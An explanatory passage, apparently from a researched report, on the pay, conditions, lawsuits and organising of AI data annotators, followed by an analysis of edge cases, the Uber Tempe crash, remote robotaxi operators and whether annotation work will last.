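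Similarly, in the United States, workers who trained Google's AI through Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, and Google ended the contract a year later, in 2024. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the rise was the reason. If Google was trying to get back to $10 an hour, it does not seem to have succeeded, since a Telus employee who rated its search results said in 2025 that Telus paid $12 to $14. Work also does not always move to where wages are lowest. While Kenya was losing tasks in 2023, the United States was gaining the best-paid ones, because clients wanted American English and professional knowledge.

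Mushro blames monopsony, a market in which one or a few buyers can hold prices down. The evidence for this is strongest for deals between developers and vendors. Silva finds that a single client sometimes accounts for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. Google provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, and losing the contract forced Appen to cut $13.5 million in costs. Telus warns investors that large clients may push for lower prices.

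Annotators can choose between many vendors. A business database that Silva consulted lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling. If annotators could switch freely, a vendor that paid a quarter of its rival's rate would have to raise its pay or lose its workers. The large pay differences on AITraining.jobs suggest that switching is difficult, perhaps because each new vendor requires more unpaid tests and the highest-paying vendors accept few people. Some of the differences are probably less unfair than they look, since a broad category like medicine includes both surgeons and nursing assistants.

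AI developers' bargaining power keeps wages low mainly where they can easily replace the workers. The same handful of developers pay for both basic labelling and experts who earn over $100 an hour, so the small number of buyers cannot fully explain low pay.

Independent contractors in the United States have no right to a minimum wage or overtime, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that contractors had a median wage of $20.50 an hour, close to the $21 for full-time employees and well above the $14.60 for part-time ones. Only 21 contractors reported a wage, so the figure is rough. Contractors also did more unpaid training, with 56 percent doing some, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees. A contractor paid the median wage for 29 hours a week would have to work nearly 12 more hours unpaid before their effective pay fell to the part-time median.

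Contractor status thus lowers pay more through what the hourly rate leaves out than through the rate itself. Contractors also have to pay for their own health insurance and go unpaid on holidays and sick days, although many vendor employees are hardly better off. Only 23 percent of all respondents had health insurance from their employer.

Piece rates and time limits put the risk of a slow task on the worker. A former Outlier worker described tasks that gave workers two hours to make a chatbot break its rules and paid nothing if they failed. If such a task pays $40 and a worker uses the full two hours each time but succeeds on only three of four tasks, she earns $120 for eight hours, or $15 an hour instead of $20. A faster worker can earn more than $20 an hour, but the vendor sets the time limit and can shorten it when too many people finish early.

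### Why people take the work

Many annotators prefer the work to the alternatives they have. Anna, who trained Sparrow in Texas for about $14 an hour plus bonuses, enjoyed the work and compared its pay with the $10 an hour at her local Dollar General store. With 35 paid hours a week, she could spend another 14 hours unpaid and still average $10 an hour. Lewis earned about $30 an hour and called the work "satisfying and stimulating".

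For others, the main attraction is working from home. Thirty-four percent of the respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said they had a disability. One worker had caught COVID three times at an on-campus job and did not want to risk it again. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or napped because she couldn't afford childcare. People like them would be worse off if the work disappeared or moved to an office, and many wanted to keep their jobs with better pay.

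In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, de los Santos and colleagues surveyed 100 crowdworkers in 16 countries and found that they took pride in their work. Scale AI told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its workers was "overwhelmingly positive".

People who choose annotation probably do so because it is better than their other options, but those options may be very poor. Mira Wallis, who studies data workers at Humboldt University in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that for some it is "the best of bad alternatives". In Egypt, 83 percent of workers said they did it mainly because they needed the money. Workers who leave, like John, also tend to drop out of surveys, which makes annotators as a group look more satisfied than they are.

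### Claims over wages and contractor status

The most important American case so far began in December 2024, when Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleged that Outlier attracted people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut their pay. McKinney argued that he and others were really employees, so Scale AI owed them the minimum wage, overtime and paid breaks.

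California presumes that a worker is an employee. To show otherwise, a company must pass all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is especially hard for vendors to meet, because a company that sells labelled data would struggle to argue that labelling is outside its usual business.

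Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement without admitting liability. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that the court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI as contractors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees, or 50 hours' pay at $25 an hour.

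Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the annotators were employees. The US Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale AI over possible breaches of federal wage law since at least August 2024, but Gazetteer SF reports that it dropped the inquiry in 2025.

Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* reports that McKinney's law firm has also sued Surge AI in California, with similar claims. The complaint alleges that Surge controls its contractors too closely and does not pay them for extensive training and testing. Workers had told Dzieza in 2023 that Surge did pay for training, so its practice may have varied between projects or changed over time.

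The case covering the most workers was filed against Mercor in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the claim that Mercor wrongly treated more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). A private arbitrator would then decide it, and workers often have to bring such claims one at a time. Few lawyers would take an individual case over a few hundred dollars in unpaid training, even if thousands of other people had the same claim.

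## Tedium, irregular work and surveillance

Annotators quit because of tedium as well as low pay. More than half of the recruits at Joe's training camp in Nairobi usually dropped out before the end. Joe told Dzieza that some people can't stay in one place for long, and admitted that the work "is very boring".

### What makes a task tedious

Much of the tedium comes from repetition. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) describes interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes on images for drones and vending machines. The long hours gave them chronic eye strain and back pain.

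Annotators can't let their minds wander much. Someone working from the 43-page clothing guide has to remember its exceptions for every picture. The rules also override common sense, and one annotator told Dzieza that the job was to think like a robot. Annotators also had to decide whether a wicker bowl full of apples is still a "decorative bowl".

Few annotators know what their answers are used for. One worker labelled the emotions of people phoning Domino's to order pizza, looked up the company behind the site, and felt that making its 25-year-old owner a billionaire was a waste of a life. Lewis, who found his own work stimulating, said the one change he wanted was to know more about what happened "on the other end". A worker who had labelled satellite images told AWU-CWA and TechEquity much the same, and hoped the result was "not something horrible".

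Annotators also have little say over the rules, even when they can see what is wrong with them. A fact-checker in Florida said that instructions often went through three or four revisions, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75 percent of unusable work. A reviewer with no expertise in business marked down answers from a former Outlier worker who had it. Rather than deal with an appeal, managers often preferred that workers raise their average by doing more tasks.

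Kinyua (2026), in *Human Capital*, describes a colleague at an organisation called Tech for Animals, which explains to him what the AI is for and includes him in decisions. This made him realise how badly he and others had been treated elsewhere, though his tasks may be just as repetitive as theirs.

Other people enjoy annotation without any such arrangement. Kanyugi, of the Data Labelers Association, once worked four-hour shifts at CloudFactory, with simple tasks in the morning and a harder project in the afternoon. He liked the variety but not the pay, Arets reports in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Variety does not always help. A GlobalLogic worker enjoyed checking a chatbot's answers for accuracy and tone and had become good at it, but the company changed her tasks without warning. She now does something different every day and rarely uses what she learned.

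The researcher Claartje ter Hoeven surveyed more than 5,000 platform data workers and classed 73 percent as "explorers", who often do the work temporarily or occasionally. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that some are older people who treat it as a pastime, like the mobile game Candy Crush. A task that is pleasant for twenty minutes may be miserable for people who do it all day, and those people may do most of the work though they are a minority. If 73 explorers each worked two hours a week and 27 other people each worked 30, the explorers would do only 15 percent of the hours.

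### Boom and bust

Developers need annotation in bursts. Training a large model takes an enormous amount at first, and later updates take less. Engineers want each batch quickly so they can meet a launch date. Dzieza reports that a developer may need thousands of annotators for months, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists, then thousands again.

Suppose a developer wants 300,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and each takes ten minutes. Those 50,000 hours of work could employ 25 people full-time for a year, at 2,000 hours each. If the developer wants the results in two weeks, the vendor needs 625 people working 40 hours a week, and then has no more work for them.

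A vendor that employed those 625 people permanently would have to pay them between projects, while contractors paid only for tasks cost it almost nothing as they wait. Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, told Dzieza that for now the workers bear the cost of the fluctuations in work.

In principle, a vendor with many clients could even out the work. Joe tried this on a small scale after the training camps closed. He rented an office in Nairobi and found contracts for various labeling jobs, including construction blueprints and insect-damaged fruit. Some weeks there was nothing to do because the clients were still collecting data. When the data arrived, he had to hire short-term contractors to meet the deadline. He knew from experience how irregular work affects people, but he could offer little else. He had started with two full-time employees and was down to one.

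Large vendors often recruit far ahead of demand. Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from the vendor Mindrift between mid-March and mid-July 2025, yet many people who had already joined said they went weeks or months without tasks. Advertising makes sense for Mindrift even when it has no work to give, because a large pool of idle workers lets it start the next project at once.

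This means annotators must always be ready to work. Victor, the Kenyan who labelled elbows and knees, got into the habit of waking every three hours to check for tasks, because new projects often appeared very late at night. This was probably during working hours at Scale AI in San Francisco, which is ten or eleven hours behind Nairobi. Victor once stayed up so long that his eyes swelled and his mother asked what was wrong with them. Time zones don't fully explain the odd hours, since Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk from Michigan, said that she and others left their computers on overnight and started work at 3 a.m. when a good job came up.

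Projects can begin and end suddenly. Annotators on Remotasks spent hours on instructions and unpaid training, did perhaps a dozen tasks, and then found that the project had ended. Kinyua knew a man who moved his children to a better neighbourhood when he had work and back to a slum when it stopped.

### Suspensions and bans

An annotator can also lose access while there is still plenty of work. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31 percent of the American respondents said an employer or platform had suspended them, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. (The text beside the first figure calls it "nearly a quarter", so one of the two is wrong.)

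A former Outlier worker logged in one February and found a notice about violating "community guidelines". Customer support sent what looked like a template email. The worker wrote a farewell message to a favourite manager, who got the account restored after three months. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account for no good reason and that nobody had looked at the case until the manager intervened.

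Platforms do have to deal with cheating. Some Kenyan annotators rented servers to disguise their location and bought fake identity documents, and Scale AI suspended the accounts it caught. Dzieza lost his account and about $1.50 in earnings during one of these crackdowns, presumably because he had been looking at tasks offered in other countries. Pawloski said that Amazon gives few reasons for suspensions to avoid helping scammers. This justifies keeping the detection methods secret, but a platform could still have a person review each case and pay for work it has already accepted. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a man who lost access to an account holding nearly $1,000 and got it back only two years later.

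Annotators who do good work can still lose their accounts if the vendor leaves the country. In March 2024 Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI left Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

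### Time limits, monitoring and training

Sixty-nine percent of the American respondents had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of them said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60 percent at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

Tight time limits can defeat the purpose of hiring people. Andrew Lauzon, who rated answers for Google's chatbot Gemini at GlobalLogic, said raters were told to ask Gemini when they didn't know something instead of spending an hour on research. Raters who do this may repeat Gemini's mistakes instead of correcting them.

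AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed workers whose accounts suggest how monitoring feels, but they give no figure for how many employers do it. One woman who checked facts for a GlobalLogic subcontractor had five minutes per task and described herself as "a factory worker for knowledge". In Kenya, Kanyugi had to turn on his webcam while software tracked what he did on his computer. He does not know whether the company kept the pictures. In earlier research on outsourcing firms, Tighanimine and colleagues found that workers who missed a time or accuracy target could lose pay or their jobs.

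A vendor that pays by the hour has some reason to check that people working from home are at their desks, but it can do without the most intrusive methods. In 2024, contractors for Google Help at the outsourcing firm Accenture negotiated a union contract that bans software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements. The contract also gives them 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay.

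In the survey, 46 percent of respondents said that at least several times a week they got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, which is a high share. The survey's claim that 87 percent "regularly" got such tasks overstates the problem, because it counts everyone except the 13 percent who said this never happened. That includes 37 percent who said it happened at least once a month.

In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers she saw. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons, so if her work was similarly subjective, she could meet the target only by guessing what the checker would say. Only 14 percent of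 respondents said the standards they had to meet were completely clear.

### Disturbing material

Training a model to recognise violence or pornography requires labelled examples, so someone has to look at them. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography frame by frame. He then went to a second job, where he posed as an AI companion and exchanged sexual messages with strangers. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and could no longer be intimate with his wife. It is impossible to tell how much of this came from annotation and how much from the second job.

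Much of the evidence on psychological harm concerns content moderators, who decide which posts a social media site should remove. James Oyange took such a job in Nairobi, thinking it was customer service in a call centre. He told Cockerell (*In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, 2025) that he began to look at people in the street and wonder whether they could do what he had seen in videos at work. Annotators may see similar material. Kanyugi's projects included pictures of dead bodies, but most annotation involves no such material.

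Seventy percent of the American respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could refuse or move to another project, while 11 percent said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. But even with the option to refuse, a Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured expected to have no tasks left after opting out.

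Their employers offered little help:

| Support from the employer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No mental health support | 62% |
| Therapy by phone or video | 22% |
| Paid "wellness time" | 11% |
| A limit on time spent on sensitive content | 1% |
| Other services | 9% |

Some of the 62 percent may need less support because they never see anything disturbing. The lack of time limits is harder to excuse, since 70 percent had been asked for consent but only 1 percent had a limit. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, suggests moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year. One worker's employer instead sent emails about healthy habits, illustrated with a cartoon character.

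### Organising in Kenya

Kanyugi and nine other data workers formed a group at the end of 2023. They wanted a trade union but found it difficult to start one in Kenya. In August 2024 some of them met German content moderators from Essen who had won screen breaks and glasses to reduce eye strain. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua recalls being in awe of these modest gains. The Kenyans launched the Data Labelers Association on 13 February 2025, with Kinyua as president.

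Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that 339 people joined the association in its first week. It had 800 members within a few months, most of whom kept their membership secret for fear of the platforms. One member said her employer had dismissed her for speaking up on behalf of others. The association offers legal help and mental health workshops, and Asia is now its secretary general.

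Under the association's code of conduct, employers should provide fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave. The association began drafting the code in 2025 with two government ministries and Kenya's human rights organisation, among others. According to MEA-INDL (2025), a conference on digital labour, Kinyua helped develop both the code and a model contract. Kanyugi said CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses.

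The code is voluntary, and another vendor's record is a reason to be cautious about voluntary promises. Sama invited Fairwork to assess its working conditions in 2023 and at first met none of the standards. It then made 24 changes to its policies, which raised its score to 5 out of 10. The score fell to 3 in Fairwork's follow-up (2025), as Tighanimine and colleagues note. Kenya's government has also drafted a policy with minimum standards for pay transparency, mental health support and workplace conditions, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers*. The policy could cover employers who would never sign a code, if the government adopts and enforces it.

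Other workers have focused on gathering evidence. The Data Workers' Inquiry has published research by 19 data workers, some of it as comics and films. One report examines how Amazon pays some Mechanical Turk workers in gift cards. Workers can find colleagues and notice practices that an outside researcher would miss, though their reports are not representative surveys. Tighanimine and colleagues, five of whom belong to the African Content Moderators Union, used European data protection law to demand documents from outsourcing firms. They obtained employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that the firms had never given the workers who signed them.

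### Dismissals at GlobalLogic and Covalen

In August 2025 more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Most of the dispute concerns GlobalLogic, which hired some raters directly and others through subcontractors. Android Headlines' *Google reportedly lays off hundreds of AI workers amid labor rights disputes* reports that some raters earned up to $32 an hour and others as little as $18 for similar work. Workers discussed the pay gap on internal chat channels, and some considered forming a union. GlobalLogic then allegedly banned the channels during working hours and dismissed several of the most outspoken workers.

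At least two of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*. They will need to show that they were dismissed for organising, which is difficult when so many others lost their jobs at the same time. Google replied that the workers were GlobalLogic's employees, not its own.

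Covalen, an outsourcing firm in Dublin, provides content moderation and AI training for Meta. It began consulting staff about redundancies in November 2025 and declined to comment on reports that about 400 jobs were at risk. The Communications Workers' Union's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026) reports that Covalen offered only the legal minimum of two weeks' pay per year of service plus one week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone who had worked there for three years would get at most €4,200. Staff went on strike in January 2026, in what The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* calls Ireland's first tech sector strike.

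That April, Covalen announced another 720 potential redundancies, and workers held more strikes in May over redundancy pay and union recognition. Most of those affected by the second round were annotators, according to WIRED's *‘We’re Just Getting the Crumbs Here’*. They checked the output of Meta's models for illicit content and wrote prompts meant to get past the models' safeguards.

Meta told WIRED that the protesters were not its employees and that staffing decisions were up to Covalen. But RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins* reports that Meta had announced in March that more advanced AI would reduce its reliance on outside suppliers for content moderation. Meta largely decided how much work there would be, although Covalen chose whom to dismiss and what to pay them.

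## What counts as an edge case

Meta assumed in its announcement that better models need less human help. A common reply is that models will keep failing on unusual inputs, which engineers call edge cases, and that people will have to label those inputs. But people also use the term for failures that new labels would not fix.

An edge case is an input that a system handles badly because little or nothing like it was in its training data. Whether a scene is an edge case therefore depends on the system. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman describes an early vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A road worker in a yellow jacket is a common sight, but was an edge case for that system and would be routine for one trained on roadworks.

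An unfamiliar input is not always an edge case. Chatbots correctly answer many questions that nobody has asked before, because they have learned enough from similar ones.

Gaps in training data also occur between familiar situations. Data that covers dry roads and roads in the rain may include no roads that are still damp after the rain has stopped. Other gaps involve new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both situations for a model to learn the difference.

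Safety engineers often use the term differently. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), a vocabulary entry from Britain's standards body, defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, and a corner case as a combination of such values. By that definition, exceptionally thick fog is an edge case no matter how many foggy pictures a model has trained on. That definition helps in planning tests, but the one based on training data matters more for annotation, because annotators can change what is in the data. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) finds no agreed definition and notes that researchers often use "edge case" and "corner case" interchangeably.

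*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) also defines edge cases by their absence from the training data. By this definition, a case stops being an edge case once a developer adds it to the data, even though one new clip among millions may not change what the model does.

### Failures with other causes

Several other problems resemble edge cases but call for different remedies:

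- An ambiguous item, such as leopard print when the label must name one colour. Annotators reasonably differ on it, and a thousand more labelled examples would only reproduce their disagreement.
- A labelling mistake, such as shirt reflections that annotators left unlabelled. The training data may contain plenty of reflected shirts, so the developer needs to correct the existing labels.
- A rare but well-covered category, such as Burmese cats. Few everyday photographs contain one, but a model trained on several hundred labelled pictures of them has had plenty of practice.
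- A change in the world, such as new packaging that confuses a smart refrigerator. The training data was adequate until a dairy redesigned its milk carton.
- An input designed to deceive, such as a spam email reworded to get past a filter. Once annotators have labelled the new version, the sender can write another.

The last two can overlap with edge cases, since a new carton or a new kind of spam may be unlike anything in the training data. But the developer could not have prevented the failure by collecting data more carefully the first time. A change in the world can also mislead a model without leaving any gap in its data. When "sick" became slang for "excellent", a model might have had thousands of examples of the word, all labeled according to the old meaning.

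### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Dzieza uses the crash to illustrate edge cases. He writes that Uber had programmed the car to avoid cyclists and pedestrians, but that it could not interpret someone walking a bicycle.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found a longer chain of causes. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet away. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted the object's path.

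| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
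| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted each object's path from how objects of its class usually move and from the object's earlier positions. Vehicles and bicycles, for example, usually follow their lane. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. More than four seconds after first detecting her, it still had not determined that she was crossing the road.

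The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's engineers had not programmed it to assume that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Starting from no braking, the car would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, more than it had left.

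Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The safety driver got no alert during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash when the delay ended, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking as hard as permitted to reduce the impact.

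The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched that off. The two companies said that the radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

All this left the safety driver as the main protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid the crash.

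The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The cars had cameras facing their drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems, and get worse as the failures become rarer.

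### What more labels could have changed

More labelled data might have saved Herzberg. If annotators had labelled thousands of examples of people pushing bicycles at night, the software might have recognised her as a pedestrian early on and kept that classification. It could then have used her movement to predict that she would cross. Uber probably had recordings of similar scenes, since its cars had driven that 11-mile route about 50,000 times and its drivers said they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks.

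It is less clear that a shortage of labels caused the misclassification. One passage of the NTSB report attributes it to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The report does not describe the training data, so nobody can tell from it whether a woman pushing a bicycle was an edge case in the strict sense.

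Uber mainly changed the design afterwards. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before it would have hit her and braked in time. But that version combined several changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better recognition.

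Volvo's simulation is better evidence that the crash was preventable without new labels from Uber. In the simulation, the factory braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, the British research centre Thatcham Research staged a similar crossing on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

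Labels could therefore have fixed one weakness, but the rest of the design made it far more dangerous. Uber could have labelled every person pushing a bicycle in Arizona, and its car could still have hit someone pushing a shopping trolley if the software kept reclassifying the trolley.

For this reason, Koopman goes too far when he writes that any mistake by a self-driving car is by definition an edge case unless the equipment is defective. At Tempe, the one-second delay worked as Uber's engineers intended, and no training example would have removed it. His claim fits newer "end-to-end" systems better, because they learn more of their driving from data and rely less on handwritten rules. He suspects that bad driving behaviour is harder to train out of these systems.

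### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

People use "human in the loop" both for annotation, where someone labels a difficult case afterwards so that a later version of the model can learn from it, and for dealing with the case while it is happening, which is not annotation.

Uber's test cars originally carried two people. The safety driver watched the road, and an "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to note unusual events and odd behaviour by the car. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. A tagger's notes could only help engineers improve the software later, but having a second person in the car might have prevented the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. That person might have spotted her or made it awkward for the driver to watch television.

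Robotaxis have no driver on board, so their operators employ remote staff. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

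Like an annotator, the agent answered a yes-or-no question about what a camera showed, but the answer controlled one car at one moment. The mistake took effect at once, whereas an annotator's mistake can be outvoted or corrected before the model learns from it. If Waymo had also stored the answer for training, it would have become a wrong label.

Other remote work produces no label. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Some of the jobs Dzieza describes are also done live, such as checking a security camera's alert before the alarm sounds. These jobs count as annotation only if someone keeps the answers to train or test a model.

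Koopman argues that the industry really relies on remote staff to handle edge cases, because there are too many cases to train for. The car must first detect that it needs help, which is difficult because models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. The person who responds must then understand the scene and have enough time and control over the car to resolve the problem. In Austin, the car sent a request for help and waited, but received the wrong answer.

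Labelling afterwards can fail too. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district has reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, and the violations continued after Waymo recalled its cars for a software update in December 2025. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. But the January incident is poor evidence that the software had learned nothing, because the car did stop and a person gave it the wrong answer.

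The two jobs also grow for different reasons. A developer can label a new kind of scene once and send the improved model to every car, but live questions increase with the number of cars on the road. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis each ask a one-minute question every two hours. Answering them would take 1,500 minutes per hour, enough to keep 25 people busy. Twice as many cars would need 50 people, unless better software reduced the number of questions.

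In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to say.

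## The argument that edge cases keep people in the work

Annotation "is never really finished", Dzieza writes, because of edge cases. As people use AI in more places, for legal and medical advice for example, more of these cases will turn up and developers will need more people to sort them out. The argument has four premises:

1. New kinds of case keep arriving.
2. Failures on them cost enough to be worth fixing.
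3. Fixing them takes labels from people.
4. All this adds up to lasting work for many people.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If models can label the hard cases themselves, or a few dozen specialists can label them all, the work could employ few people even if new cases never stop arriving.

### The last-mile paradox

Gray and Suri (2019) make an older version of this argument in *Ghost Work*. The two, an anthropologist and a computer scientist, spent five years studying online task workers in the United States and India. They define automation's "last mile" as the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do. Workers help to close the gap for one task, and engineers then move them on to a harder one. Social media companies, for instance, needed people to moderate posts, used their decisions to improve the filtering software, and still needed people for the posts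 that the software got wrong. They call this pattern, in which trying to eliminate human labour creates new tasks for humans, the "paradox of automation's last mile".

They write that this "always" happens, which is more than their evidence can show. But in the same passage they say "we can't be sure" whether anyone will ever complete the last mile, and they describe the jobs as temporary. After a natural disaster, for example, a search engine may need people to interpret a sudden rush of unfamiliar searches, but that job ends once the software has learned from their answers.

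Gray and Suri mainly discuss new uses for AI, while Dzieza's article focuses on what existing systems still get wrong. Dzieza also made the point about new uses in Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023). Programs that could recognise cats and dogs no longer needed labels for them, but they helped make self-driving cars possible, and those needed far more detailed labels.

Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI made a more modest claim, telling Dzieza that annotation is "infrastructure for AI" and that the jobs will be around "for a while".

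The sociologist Antonio Casilli goes furthest, saying in *Waiting for robots* (2021) that AI systems "will never be 'fully' automated". His reasons go beyond edge cases. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) draws on interviews and a survey of 908 workers on a French platform to describe three jobs that people do for AI. They prepare training data, check what finished systems produce, and sometimes secretly stand in for software that doesn't work yet. One woman spent six months comparing short recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant with the assistant's transcriptions. The assistant was already on the market, and its maker needed her to find out how well it worked. The maker would need such checks even if new kinds of case stopped arriving.

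Casilli told Arets, in *The myth of automation*, that data work will be necessary for as long as people develop AI, because developers must keep training systems, adapting them to new customers and checking them for errors. But one of his examples from 2021 is now out of date. He wrote that autonomous vehicles still needed people actively involved in driving, and that carmakers were no closer to "level 5", a car that can drive itself anywhere. Nobody has built a level 5 car, but Waymo now runs thousands of taxis without a driver at the wheel. This doesn't refute his conclusion, which requires only "some level of human intervention", because a small remote staff would provide that.

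### Annotation as a passing stage

Many engineers, Dzieza reports, expect instead that a developer will collect as much labelled data as it can afford, train a model and, if the model works, no longer need the annotators. Gray and Suri found the same assumption among people building software with the help of online workers.

Labels can be reused. Once annotators have outlined enough closed lanes, a self-driving car developer can send the improved model to every car and use the same labels to train the next model. If there were a fixed number of things to learn, annotators would eventually finish.

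In a public exchange in 2023, Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, predicted that AI companies would soon spend as many billions on human data as on computing power. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that they would need less data as AI improved. Both had a financial interest in the question, since Wang's company sold this data and Altman's bought it.

### The chance of something new

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, as Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, recount. It is now called the Good-Turing estimate:

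chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of items seen

Suppose a company has sorted a million road scenes into kinds, and 5,000 of those kinds have turned up only once. The estimated share of further scenes that will be of a new kind is 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5 percent, or about one in 200.

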